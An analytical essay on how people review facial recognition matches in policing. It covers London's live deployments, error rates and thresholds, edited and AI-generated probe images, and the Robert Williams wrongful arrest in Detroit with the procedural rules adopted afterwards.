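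Fussey observed six deployments from beginning to end, for more than 50 hours. He spent most of that time with the officers who judged the alerts in the control room, which was a van in Soho and Romford. He also talked to officers on the street and attended briefings and debriefings. There were so few alerts that the researchers could log every outcome by hand. They then checked their figures with the force's own technical evaluation team so that both teams worked from the same numbers. A public research council, not the police, funded the research.

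The force used software from NEC, which also supplied South Wales Police, and kept the threshold at the manufacturer's recommended 0.55 throughout.

### From 42 alerts to eight correct matches

The software raised 46 alerts at the six deployments. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street officers were in place, and one for a person whom officers had already stopped that afternoon. Of the other 42, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

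| Deployment | Eligible alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
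| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Confirmed correct matches made up 19% of alerts (eight of 42) and 36% of stops (eight of 22). Part of that increase is unrelated to review, because the stops also exclude four people whom officers lost. If those four are excluded from the alerts too, the share rises from 21% (eight of 38) to 36%.

Officers caught some of the software's errors, but they also stopped nearly two misidentified people for every one correctly identified. They appear to have caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts (53%), if every rejection is treated as correct. The same calculation gives at most 76% for the Six Nations rugby matches in Cardiff.

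Newspapers and broadcasters mostly reported a different number, 81%, which is 34 of the 42 alerts. Those 34 include the 14 people whom officers wrongly stopped, the 16 rejected alerts and the four people lost in the crowd. Nobody knows who the people in the last two groups were. The ABC News reporter Guy Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, wrote that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. In the trade magazine Police Professional, Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, explained the figure as people whom the system misidentified and officers then wrongly stopped. Fussey and Murray had warned against reading the figure this way.

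### The "presumption to intervene"

Officers acted on the first seven eligible alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected an alert at 13:28 on 17 December 2018, midway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by with a much older woman on the watchlist. From then on, they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, but the rejection rate did not rise steadily. They rejected six of nine alerts on 18 December and two of eight at the first Romford deployment.

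The briefings may have contributed to this early trust. Every briefing told officers that an alert alone could not establish who someone was, but at Stratford an officer also told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Even if true, this would have been a poor reason to trust an alert, because a system could find everyone on the watchlist who walks past and still raise many alerts for other people.

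Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that the way officers worked tended to lead to a stop even when a match was in doubt. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still comparing the two pictures. This was a sensible way to keep the person in sight, but every time they did it, officers on the street tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. At Romford in January 2019, on the coldest day of the winter, a street team searched for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. Officers in the control room decided that the match was wrong only after the team had failed to find her. If the team had been quicker, they would have stopped her because of an alert that their colleagues were about to reject. Fussey and Murray suggest making it clearer whether a radio message is an instruction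 to watch someone or to stop them.

Officers in the van also intervened when they disagreed about a match, and by the second Romford deployment this was their policy. There, they could not agree about another woman and radioed for someone to stop her. The street team lost her, and the officers in the van later decided that she wasn't the woman on the watchlist.

Under that policy, adding a second reviewer could only lead to more stops. If two officers each reject 60% of false alerts and their mistakes are independent, both will reject a false alert 36% of the time. The pair will therefore send colleagues after 64% of the wrong people, compared with 40% for one officer. The pair will also find more of the right people. Whether the extra stops are worthwhile depends on how many right and wrong people walk past, which the officers in the van could not know.

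Officers were supposed to accept a match on the balance of probability, that is, if they thought it more likely right than wrong. If they had judged this well, more than half of the 22 stops should have been correct, but only eight were. This could partly be bad luck, since if each stop had a 50% chance of being correct, eight or fewer would be correct about one time in seven.

There is a reasonable case for leaning towards a stop, because the Soho and Romford watchlists were mainly for people wanted in connection with violence and an identity check may take only a few minutes. But a wrong stop could be more intrusive. At Stratford, officers stopped a man because of how he reacted to a knife arch (a walk-through metal detector) and were satisfied that he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later, other officers stopped him again because of an alert, and he had to produce identification to show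 that he was not the man on the watchlist. When someone refused to give fingerprints in the street, as happened at one of the Romford deployments, officers could arrest them and check their identity at a police station.

People approached after an alert may not realise that they can decline to answer. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports an argument by the legal scholars Yeung and Li that an alert does not by itself amount to reasonable suspicion, so the person has no legal duty to cooperate. Officers rejected more than a third of the eligible alerts, so the article goes too far in describing the presumption to intervene as a standard practice of engaging anyone the algorithm flagged.

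### Handheld devices and a second opinion that only added stops

The force gave street officers handheld devices that showed them the pictures, to help them find the right person in a crowd and to provide a second check on the control room's decision. An officer standing in front of someone can see things that a camera image may not show, such as height, build and eye colour.

The first tablet-sized devices went mostly unused in Stratford and Soho because of technical failures. Officers in Romford made extensive use of smaller devices that worked much better. These received each alert at the same moment as the van, so an officer could act before anyone in the van had made a decision. They also had no threshold. They showed a ranked list of similar faces from the watchlist rather than a single match, including some that scored below the 0.55 needed to trigger an alert in the van, so street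 officers faced the same problem as an operator reading a candidate list.

Officers with handhelds provided a second check that could have corrected some of the control room staff's mistakes. They never rejected a match that the staff had accepted, but they frequently stopped people whom the staff had decided to leave alone.

At the second Romford deployment, officers with handhelds decided to make at least five of the eight stops. Two of the five people stopped were on the watchlist, and officers arrested them; the other three were not on it. It isn't entirely clear how often the street officers overruled the team in the van. The team had rejected one of the two correct matches but was still considering the other. Fussey and Murray write that the team had rejected all three wrong matches, but according to their log of the alerts, the team was too busy with the previous alert to deal with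 one of them.

One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. A researcher nearby saw that he was distressed. The identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. The team in the van also concluded that the match was not credible, but the officers had already stopped him. His alert had a similarity score of 0.56, just above the threshold.

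If the street officers had waited to hear from the van, they would have avoided stopping the boy and at least one other person, but they would also have missed at least one wanted person.

Fussey and Murray think the broken tablets probably made rejections from the van more likely to stand in Soho, since officers on the street could not easily overrule a decision about pictures they had not seen. If so, the high rejection rate on 18 December does not necessarily mean that the officers that day were more sceptical than those in Romford.

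The handhelds could also lead officers to suspect someone without any alert. At the first Romford deployment, an officer used one to photograph somebody who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, which led to an arrest. Fussey and Murray do not count this case among the 42 because the software had not flagged anyone for the officers to review.

### Seconds to decide

At Stratford, the street team stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. This was a good place to catch people, but anyone who triggered an alert passed the team within seconds. At a normal walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, the control room has less than four seconds to compare the faces if officers stand five metres beyond the camera, and about 36 seconds if they stand 50 metres beyond it. The longer distance also gives the person more opportunity to turn off or disappear. Fussey and Murray argue that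 police should accept that risk to give reviewers more time, because most of the matches that officers checked were wrong.

Equipment failures used up the little time officers had to review a match. On 17 December in Soho, an officer in the van wanted colleagues to stop a man, but neither the radio nor the tablets worked. He leaned out of the van, tried the radio again, and then ran after the man, who had already crossed most of Leicester Square. Fussey and colleagues describe the decision to pursue him as nearly instant. A later comparison of the pictures showed that the two men had different coloured eyes and that only the man on the watchlist had moles on his face. A trained examiner would check such features, and the officer might well have noticed them with another half a minute.

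The following day, a camera in the same square caught a man's face at the bottom of the picture, with his body out of view. He had walked across the camera's whole field of view before the software matched him. Staff in the van could tell the street team only that he was in his twenties with blond hair. Leicester Square was crowded just before Christmas, and nobody found him.

Alerts also tended to arrive together. At the second Romford deployment, there were none for three hours from 10:29, but ten between 15:19 and 16:31. The alert that split opinion in the van came at 15:27, and another followed at 15:28. The officers in the van were still dealing with the first, so a street officer with a handheld device acted on the second without them and stopped the wrong person.

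The second Stratford deployment lasted ten hours and produced one alert, which matched a passing woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The control room accepted the match and suddenly became very busy. The street team was so close to the cameras that the woman had already walked on into the shopping centre. She was eventually found using the centre's security cameras, and she turned out not to be the woman on the watchlist.

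Fussey and colleagues suggest that after hours of boredom, officers may welcome an alert and be more inclined to act on it. This is plausible, but one alert is not enough to establish it, and the other deployments offer little support. On the busiest day, in Romford, officers acted on nine of 15 eligible alerts (60%), close to the 62% for the whole study. Fussey and Murray recommend measuring how officers' decisions change after long quiet periods. Researchers have since studied time pressure in laboratory experiments, where they can hold the alerts constant.

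### Correct matches that the van rejected or doubted

Street officers in Romford inadvertently tested the van operators' decisions when they stopped people whose matches the operators had rejected. At 16:00 on 14 February, the software matched a passer-by with someone on the watchlist at a score of 0.56. The operators rejected the match, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway, confirmed the match with an identity check, and arrested them.

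Street officers checked three or four people (Fussey and Murray's two accounts differ) whose alerts had been rejected by operators in the van, and one was a correct match. Three or four cases are far too few to estimate how often rejections were wrong. The sample was probably also biased, because street officers presumably chose to stop people who they thought looked like the watchlist photograph.

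In two of the 16 rejections that nobody checked, the software had matched a man with a woman, and in another the two people were of different ethnicities. Those three rejections were almost certainly correct. Three more were based on age, which is a much less reliable reason. An apparent age difference was misleading in the Soho case, where an officer stopped the right person while his colleagues in the van were still deliberating over a small picture that the system would not enlarge. The log gives no reason for the other ten rejections.

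Officers would therefore probably have missed two of the eight confirmed matches if they had all waited for the control room. That doesn't mean they were right to rush, because, as Fussey and Murray point out about the Soho case, no other alert that day led to a confirmed match. An officer who had run after everyone the system flagged would have stopped many people needlessly.

A correct match could also lead officers to someone they no longer had reason to stop. In Romford, one person was correctly matched, but the watchlist was out of date and the courts had already dealt with the case. The same person set off a second alert about an hour later. In Soho, a correctly matched person said that the offence on the list had been dealt with, and police arrested them for a less serious one. Comparing faces more carefully would not have prevented either stop. One of the wrong matches in Soho also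 led to an arrest, because the person was wanted for something else.

### What a higher threshold would have done

Fussey and Murray give the similarity score of every alert in Soho and Romford, though not in Stratford, so readers can work out which of the 37 eligible alerts a higher threshold would have removed. The alerts for all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped at these four deployments scored 0.60 or less. Six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more, and the other two scored 0.56.

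| Outcome in Soho and Romford | Threshold 0.55 (used) | Threshold 0.59 | Threshold 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, right person | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stopped, wrong person | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, identity unknown | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Eligible alerts | 37 | 11 | 7 |

If all the rejected alerts were false, there were 25 false alerts, not counting any among the four lost people. The officers rejected 16 of them. A threshold of 0.61 would have removed 24, including all nine that led to a wrong stop. It would also have removed two correct matches, both of which led to an arrest.

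The 0.61 threshold was picked with the results already known, and it falls between the highest-scoring wrong stop and the lowest-scoring of the six strong matches. With only eight correct matches, the next few deployments could have looked quite different. A threshold of 0.59 is a fairer test because South Wales Police were already using it at rugby matches in early 2018, before the Essex researchers' first deployment. It would have removed 20 of the 25 presumed false alerts, more than the officers did, and prevented seven of the nine wrong stops. It would also have lost the same two correct matches as 0.61. This assumes that scores were comparable between the two forces, which depends on whether they were running the same version of NEC's software.

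The real cost might have been higher. Some of the people whom officers lost or rejected may have been on the watchlist, and nearly all of their alerts would have gone too. A higher threshold in the van would also have done little about the stops that began with a handheld unless the force had applied it to those devices as well. (The force did later raise its threshold.)

Officers' judgement was weakest on alerts with low scores. Of the seven alerts at 0.61 or above, officers acted on six, and all six were correct. Of the 30 alerts below that, they acted on 15. Four of those 15 people got lost in the crowd, and of the 11 whom officers stopped, only two were on the watchlist. Fussey and colleagues several times saw officers decide to stop someone partly because the score was high, which was a fairly good reason in this trial. Officers needed their own judgement much more when scores were low,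 because the software then gave them little guidance.

### The police response and the force's own evaluation

The force saw a draft of the Essex report but chose not to use its right of reply. When the report came out in July 2019, Duncan Ball, a senior officer, complained of its "negative and unbalanced tone". Thompson reports that the force preferred an error rate of 0.1%, which counts errors as a share of all the faces the cameras scanned.

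The researchers had agreed their figures with the force's evaluation team, so this was not really a dispute about what had happened. The two kinds of error rate were far apart at the first Stratford deployment. The force published its own evaluation of all ten deployments, carried out with the National Physical Laboratory, in 2020. Citing that evaluation, *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper about when police use of the technology is proportionate, reports that the Stratford cameras compared about 10,000 people with the watchlist in six hours and raised five alerts. Even if all five were false, the error rate was 0.05% of the people scanned, half the force's figure. Officers acted on four of the five alerts, and all four people were the wrong ones. A shopper therefore had very little chance of triggering a false alert, but the officers' review did not catch the error in those four cases.

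The force's rate cannot measure how well officers review alerts, because it would be the same whether they rejected every false alert or accepted every one. The parts of the 2020 evaluation that help assess review are its counts of the people officers engaged and the action officers took.

*Face Recognition* also describes the operators in the trial as qualified officers with advanced training in the system. But Fussey and colleagues, whose field research covers both London and Wales, report that many operators had some formal or informal training and that some normally worked in non-operational roles. The Metropolitan Police brought "super-recognisers" to some deployments, but used them mainly on the street rather than in the control room, where officers first compared the pictures.

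Yeung and Li criticise the National Physical Laboratory for concluding, without concrete evidence, that the technology would help the force "stop dangerous people and make London safer". Computer Weekly reports that they also note that the laboratory's evaluation does not mention people on the watchlist whom the software missed, the same gap they found in the Welsh trial. This gap was unavoidable for wanted people. But Fussey and Murray describe a second, "blue" watchlist of police officers and technical staff, which, like the similar test in Cardiff, could have shown how often the software missed people.

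Mixing alerts for these staff into the ordinary ones would have tested the reviewers too. The force also ran a separate trial with only volunteers on the watchlist in April 2019, after the last public deployment. Members of its evaluation team told the Essex researchers that this more artificial setting offered limited lessons for policing. This is probably right for street stops, since volunteers don't behave like wanted people, but it is less convincing for comparing two faces. The force acknowledged in its response to Yeung and Li that its testing between 2016 and 2020 "was limited".

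### London and Cardiff compared

The Essex and Cardiff researchers worked separately and compared their results only after they had collected most of their data. Fussey and colleagues think that this strengthens their shared conclusions, since both teams had noticed many of the same things. One was that officers' deference to the algorithm was "largely habitual", although some officers remained sceptical. (Their article includes the repeated alert from Romford in its table, so its totals are slightly higher than those in the Essex report.)

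London officers accepted 26 of 42 alerts, which has been cited as evidence that they deferred to the system. By itself, that share doesn't show deference, because officers should accept nearly all the alerts from a very accurate system. The first seven alerts and the case of the man in Leicester Square are better evidence, although the officer in Leicester Square had so little time that haste may explain the mistake just as well.

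South Wales operators accepted 3% of alerts from the old algorithm and 26% from the new one, compared with 62% in London. London officers, who saw only a handful of alerts a day, may have taken each one more seriously than South Wales operators, who saw hundreds. London's alerts may also have been better, at least compared with those from the Champions League final, where the watchlist photographs were poor. London officers also tended to resolve disagreements by stopping the person, which would have raised their acceptance rate.

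The results of the stops were much more alike. Of the alerts that operators accepted and officers managed to check, most were for the wrong person in both places, with seven of 12 wrong at the Six Nations matches (58%) and 14 of 22 in London (64%), though these numbers are small.

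## Edited and poor-quality photographs submitted for searches, from 2019

The London officers compared passers-by with unaltered pictures from a camera. In a database search, however, investigators can first edit the probe image or replace it with a picture of somebody else. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), written by Clare Garvie for the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology, documents both practices in United States police departments. Much of the evidence came from the New York Police Department (NYPD). According to Fox 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, Garvie obtained 3,700 pages on how the department edited photographs after more than two years of litigation. The NYPD had first told her that the records were exempt, and then that it had none.

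### Lookalikes and sketches

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and a search returned no useful candidates. A detective in the NYPD's Facial Identification Section thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a picture of Harrelson instead. They chose someone from the results who they believed was the man in the pharmacy, and the case ended in an arrest for petty theft. Detective Tom Markiewicz described this "celebrity comparison" in a presentation in September 2018. The section also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

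The software had ranked people by their resemblance to Harrelson. Only the detectives compared the candidates with the suspect's face, using an image that had already proved too poor for a useful search.

Garvie also found at least half a dozen departments that allowed searches with artists' sketches or computer-generated composites. The Maricopa County Sheriff's Office in Arizona recommended sketches in a brochure for its officers, and a presentation about the system in Washington County, Oregon, included a search with a drawing as a "real world example". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, doubted that sketches would work but still allowed them. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told users to search with a photograph of a real person. Markiewicz said the NYPD had tried sketches and found that they "do not work".

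In a 2013 experiment, commercial software searched 10,000 photographs and returned 200 candidates for each image. The right person was among them for 4.1% of forensic sketches and 6.7% of composites, compared with the 2% expected from picking 200 photographs at random. The reviewer of such a list would usually have 200 wrong faces and only the sketch to compare them with. The artist has to draw a jaw even if the witness does not remember it, and the reviewer cannot tell which features the witness remembered.

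### Pasted, mirrored and redrawn faces

Other NYPD documents describe edits to photographs of the actual suspect.

| Edit | Where the new detail came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an open mouth with a closed one | Lips of a model found through Google | 2018 presentation and training records |
| Replacing closed or averted eyes | Another person's open eyes, found through Google | 2018 presentation and a magazine interview |
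| Completing a partly hidden face | A mirror image of the visible half | Slides on partial faces |
| Redrawing a left cheek and whole chin | Pixels copied with an editing tool | Slides on partial faces |
| Making a "virtual probe" | The face of a second person thought to look similar | Slides on partial faces |
| Turning a face towards the camera | A 3D model, partly based on an average face | A sample case and software manuals |

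Harper's' *Readings* (2019) quotes NYPD training materials as advising that a search is still possible "with moderate disfigurement".

These edits differ from cropping or brightening a picture, which only adjusts what the camera recorded. Flipping a whole selfie that a phone has reversed is also an adjustment. Mirroring half a face to replace the other half invents detail, since real faces are not symmetrical. The 3D model both adjusts and invents, because it moves the visible features to a new angle and estimates the hidden ones.

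An invented feature affects the search because the software turns the whole edited face into one template, without distinguishing what the camera recorded from what the detective added. If a detective pastes in a wide mouth, people with wide mouths will tend to score higher. If the culprit's mouth is narrow, his photograph may drop off the candidate list, and no reviewer can choose it.

The reviewer may then make the problem worse by comparing candidates with the edited picture. A candidate's wide mouth will look like evidence that he is the culprit, although it only shows that he resembles the model from Google. The culprit, if he is still on the list, may look like a poor match because his mouth is different.

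Suppose each facial feature in a picture always matches the culprit and matches one stranger in three by chance, independently of the other features. If four recorded features agree, the evidence favours a match by 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A reviewer who also counts two pasted features would put it at 729 to 1, overstating the evidence ninefold. Even 81 to 1 is too high, because the software selected the candidate for his resemblance to the picture.

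Comparing candidates with the original picture removes this second error. It cannot bring back a culprit whom the edit has removed from the list.

### The case for editing

Roger Rodriguez, who set up the NYPD's first dedicated facial recognition unit, later joined the software company Vigilant Solutions. The company's guide for police, *Facial Recognition* (2016), argues for editing photographs because most pictures from crime scenes are poor and the software may pick up similarities unrelated to identity. In one example, a probe image with closed eyes returned mostly candidates whose eyes were fully or partly closed. After an analyst placed open eyes over the closed ones, the best candidate came first. The guide also describes distorted pictures from cash machines that returned candidates with similarly distorted faces.

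Closed eyes are a real problem for a search, and correcting a known distortion is reasonable. But pasted-in eyes add no information about the suspect, although Vigilant Solutions says they add "more data". The company reports that pasting in eyes has returned matches hundreds or even thousands of times, but not how many were correct.

Its other defence is that a match is only a lead, like a call from someone who recognises a wanted person on the news, and police must still find evidence for an arrest. That is a good reason to tolerate some errors in a search, but detectives can only judge how much to trust the lead if they know the photograph was edited. The guide advises analysts to document every edit, though it notes that courtroom testimony did not require this at the time.

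After Garvie's report, the NYPD defended itself by saying that its leads had helped to identify murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. Its records for October 2011 to April 2017 show 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and only five misidentifications, with another 385 identifications pending. The five misidentifications include only mistakes that the department discovered and recorded. The figures also do not separate edited probe images from unedited ones.

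No published study appears to have measured how often editing leads to a wrongful identification yet. Researchers could measure this by searching with edited and unedited versions of the same photographs and giving reviewers the results. In some searches, they would need to remove the culprit's photograph from the database, so that any candidate a reviewer accepted would be wrong.

### Current rules

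ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) allows users to process all or part of a poor image before a search, but warns that this can make the results worse. Users must keep an audit trail and compare any candidate with the unedited image. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for facial examiners, also requires examiners to base their final opinion on the original, according to NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026).

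The NYPD now limits edits more strictly. Under its February 2026 policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), staff may only correct the brightness of a probe image, crop it or rotate it. The policy bans any change "that affects biometric identifiers", which would exclude the pasted, mirrored and redrawn features in Garvie's examples. If a picture is unsuitable, the investigator can send another. A facial recognition investigator compares each candidate with the probe image, and colleagues and a supervisor then review any possible match. The policy gives no audit results, so it does not show how consistently staff follow the rule.

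Checking the original photograph stops reviewers from treating features added by editing as evidence, but the original may be too poor to judge. South Wales operators considered about two thirds of the pictures they received too poor to search. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, says in its guidance on comparing photographs that poor quality may prevent any examination.

### How many pixels a reviewer needs

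Merino and colleagues tested how small a face can become before people can no longer compare it reliably. They took pairs of police mugshots of Black and white men, with about 100 pixels between the pupils, and shrank one picture in each pair until that distance was 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels. They then enlarged it so that both pictures appeared the same size. They used software to help choose difficult pairs, which showed either two men who looked alike or one man who looked different in each picture.

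The 100 participants were untrained students and university employees. Each judged 320 pairs, half of which showed the same person, and had up to 15 seconds for each pair. They could answer yes, probably yes, unsure, probably not or no. The certainty score in the table counts a firm answer as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0.

| Pixels between pupils | People correct, all pairs | People correct, mated | People correct, non-mated | Certainty | Software correct |
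|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Merino and colleagues conclude that people performed at chance level at ten pixels and below chance at five. This may be slightly too harsh, because "unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer, including when participants ran out of time. Based on the certainty score, at most 23% of the answers at ten pixels were "unsure". If it was 23%, participants who gave a verdict were right 66% of the time. At five pixels, the same calculation puts their accuracy at 51% at most, which is about the same as guessing.

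Higher resolutions weren't safe either. Even at 30 pixels, participants failed to reject almost a third of the pairs showing different people. Trained examiners would probably do better, though the forensic experts in the earlier experiment also did badly with the worst images.

At 10 to 30 pixels, the software was much more accurate than the participants, so it might put the right person on a candidate list even when a reviewer could not confirm the match. But the researchers had shrunk clean, front-facing mugshots, which lacked the blur and awkward angles of real security footage. Judging one pair is also much easier than searching a database. The software's threshold was meant to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. In a database of 49 million photographs, like the one in the Williams case, that would mean about 4,900 false matches.

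### Detail invented by AI

Generative AI can turn a blurred face into a sharp one, but it invents much of the detail. Enlarging a picture to four times its width and height produces 16 pixels for every original one, and many different faces could have produced the same blur. The software fills in plausible details based on the faces in its training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* that existing methods tend to produce "hallucinated faces" when they enlarge an image greatly.

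In one example from NIST, a search with the original security camera image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score. After AI sharpened the image, the search no longer returned that person. The document warns that such tools can also lead to high scores for the wrong people, and that the resulting image may not reflect the subject's age or racial features. It adds that there is no known research on how widely investigators use these tools.

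In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) evaluated how well AI reconstructs masked faces. They did so because internet users had asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of a federal immigration agent who had shot and killed someone in Minnesota. The resulting face led people to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, a newspaper publisher.

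Researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini reconstruct the faces of 91 US senators from photographs in which they wore masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. At a threshold that would falsely match one pair of strangers in 100, 8.1% of the reconstructions failed to match the right senator. At a threshold of one in a million, 52.3% failed. Ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person almost never failed to match at either threshold.

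The result also depended on chance. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT reconstruct one senator's face 100 times, the similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Judging by their figures, the strictest threshold was about 0.42, so the same senator would have matched in some attempts and not in others. An investigator could keep generating faces until a search returned someone plausible, but each new face could also return different lookalikes.

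This is good evidence that searches using AI reconstructions miss the right person, but it does not show how often they return a wrong one. The researchers set the false match rates using ordinary photographs of strangers, not reconstructed faces. They also did not compare these searches with searches using the original masked pictures, so removing the mask may still help in some cases.

*A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (Siddiqui and Rafi, 2026) proposes using AI to restore faces in surveillance images and then adjusting the length of the candidate list. When a match is less certain, the software returns more faces to keep the chance of omitting the right person below a chosen limit. This guarantee depends on testing the system beforehand with similar images, and it does not cover the reviewer's mistakes. The method would also give reviewers the longest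 lists for the worst pictures, when they are least able to reject a lookalike.

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, make a basic sketch from a witness interview and then use ChatGPT to turn it into a lifelike picture, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). They have released these pictures to the public, but there is no report that they have used one for a database search. If a police force did so, the reviewer would have a sharp, realistic face to compare with the candidates, but no original photograph of the suspect to check.

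## Wrongful arrests after database searches in the United States, 2020–2026

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop, although he had been nowhere near it at the time. The search that produced his name used a very poor picture of the thief, cropped but otherwise unedited. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that helped represent Williams when he sued, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. The lawsuit revealed search records and sworn testimony that police rarely publish. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court tested his allegations about individual officers.

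### How the error reached a magistrate

A man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018. Five months later, a detective requested a search using stills from the security video. King (2023), a computer scientist hired by Williams's lawyers, estimates in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* that the thief's pupils were only 17 to 20 pixels apart. At about that size, the untrained participants in Merino and colleagues' experiment often misjudged pairs of faces, even though the pictures had no shadows or caps.

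Detroit's staff could have refused to search with such a picture, but they sent it to the Michigan State Police. An analyst there recorded its quality as "poor" and searched anyway. Two algorithms returned 243 candidates each, and the analyst chose Williams's expired driving licence photograph, which was ninth on one of the lists.

By then, there were several signs that the search had failed. The analyst had also tried an FBI system, which returned no candidates. One of the two Michigan algorithms did not list Williams at all, and the other left out his current licence photograph. King thinks this omission should have made the match obviously questionable. If Williams had been the thief, his newer photograph, taken closer to the date of the theft, should probably have scored well too, whereas a stranger may resemble the thief in only one picture.

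The analyst's notes covered 13 parts of the head and neck, eight of which were hidden or not fully visible. The analyst described the other five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) as consistent with Williams, but King argues that the picture had too little detail to show anything distinctive. At that resolution, "consistent" may mean only that the analyst could see no clear difference.

A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. That may be long enough to compare two faces, but the supervisor received only those two and could not see how many other candidates looked just as similar. Detroit's intelligence unit then forwarded the result to the detective without making its own comparison.

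The result carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification or "probable cause", the level of evidence that the United States Constitution requires for an arrest. Police were supposed to seek that evidence through further investigation. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Detective Donald Bussa never checked where Williams had been during the theft. Williams says he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

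A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but no employee took part in a line-up. Bussa instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the video. The complaint says that another detective had already told the contractor about the facial recognition match, and that she held a still from the video next to the photographs. She therefore made the same comparison as the analyst when she chose Williams, with six faces to choose from and no better picture of the thief.

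Bussa wrote in the request for an arrest warrant that facial recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request did not mention the poor picture, the expired licence or that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. It also left out a number plate that police had linked to the suspected thief and that had no connection to Williams. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations. Neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate who issued the warrant received the video, so they could not compare the faces themselves.

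Police had one more chance to prevent the arrest in September 2019, when Detroit banned facial recognition searches for non-violent thefts, but the complaint says the department did not apply its new rules to matches it already had. Four months later, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. Four days after the arrest, the detective on the case concluded that Williams was not the man in the video.

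Many people handled this match, but most of them knew less about it than the person before. The analyst saw all 486 candidates and the quality of the picture. The supervisor saw two photographs, and the magistrate read about a "hit". Another reviewer at the end would have helped little unless they had also received the evidence against the match.

### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The new rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce them for four years. Many address a specific failure in the Williams case.

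| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious home break-ins |
| An analyst searched with a poor picture | Staff must reject unsuitable pictures and list the defects of any they use |
| Nobody asked why his current photograph was missing | The report must give the number and dates of the person's other photographs in the database |
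| Detroit's staff forwarded the match without checking it | Two examiners and a supervisor must approve it |
| The line-up "witness" had only seen a video | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
| The detective on the case was in the room | The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is |
| A match and a line-up led to a warrant | Police need independent evidence before a line-up and before an arrest |

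Two senior officers must now approve an arrest that follows a match, and prosecutors must receive the facial recognition reports if they bring charges. The department also had to audit the arrests and warrants that followed matches from February 2017 to August 2023 and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The requirement for independent evidence is probably the most important of these rules, because some of the others would not have helped Williams much. For example, line-ups can no longer include the photograph that the software found, but Bussa had already replaced the expired licence photograph with the current one, and the contractor still chose Williams. Someone who looks like the culprit in one photograph usually does in others too.

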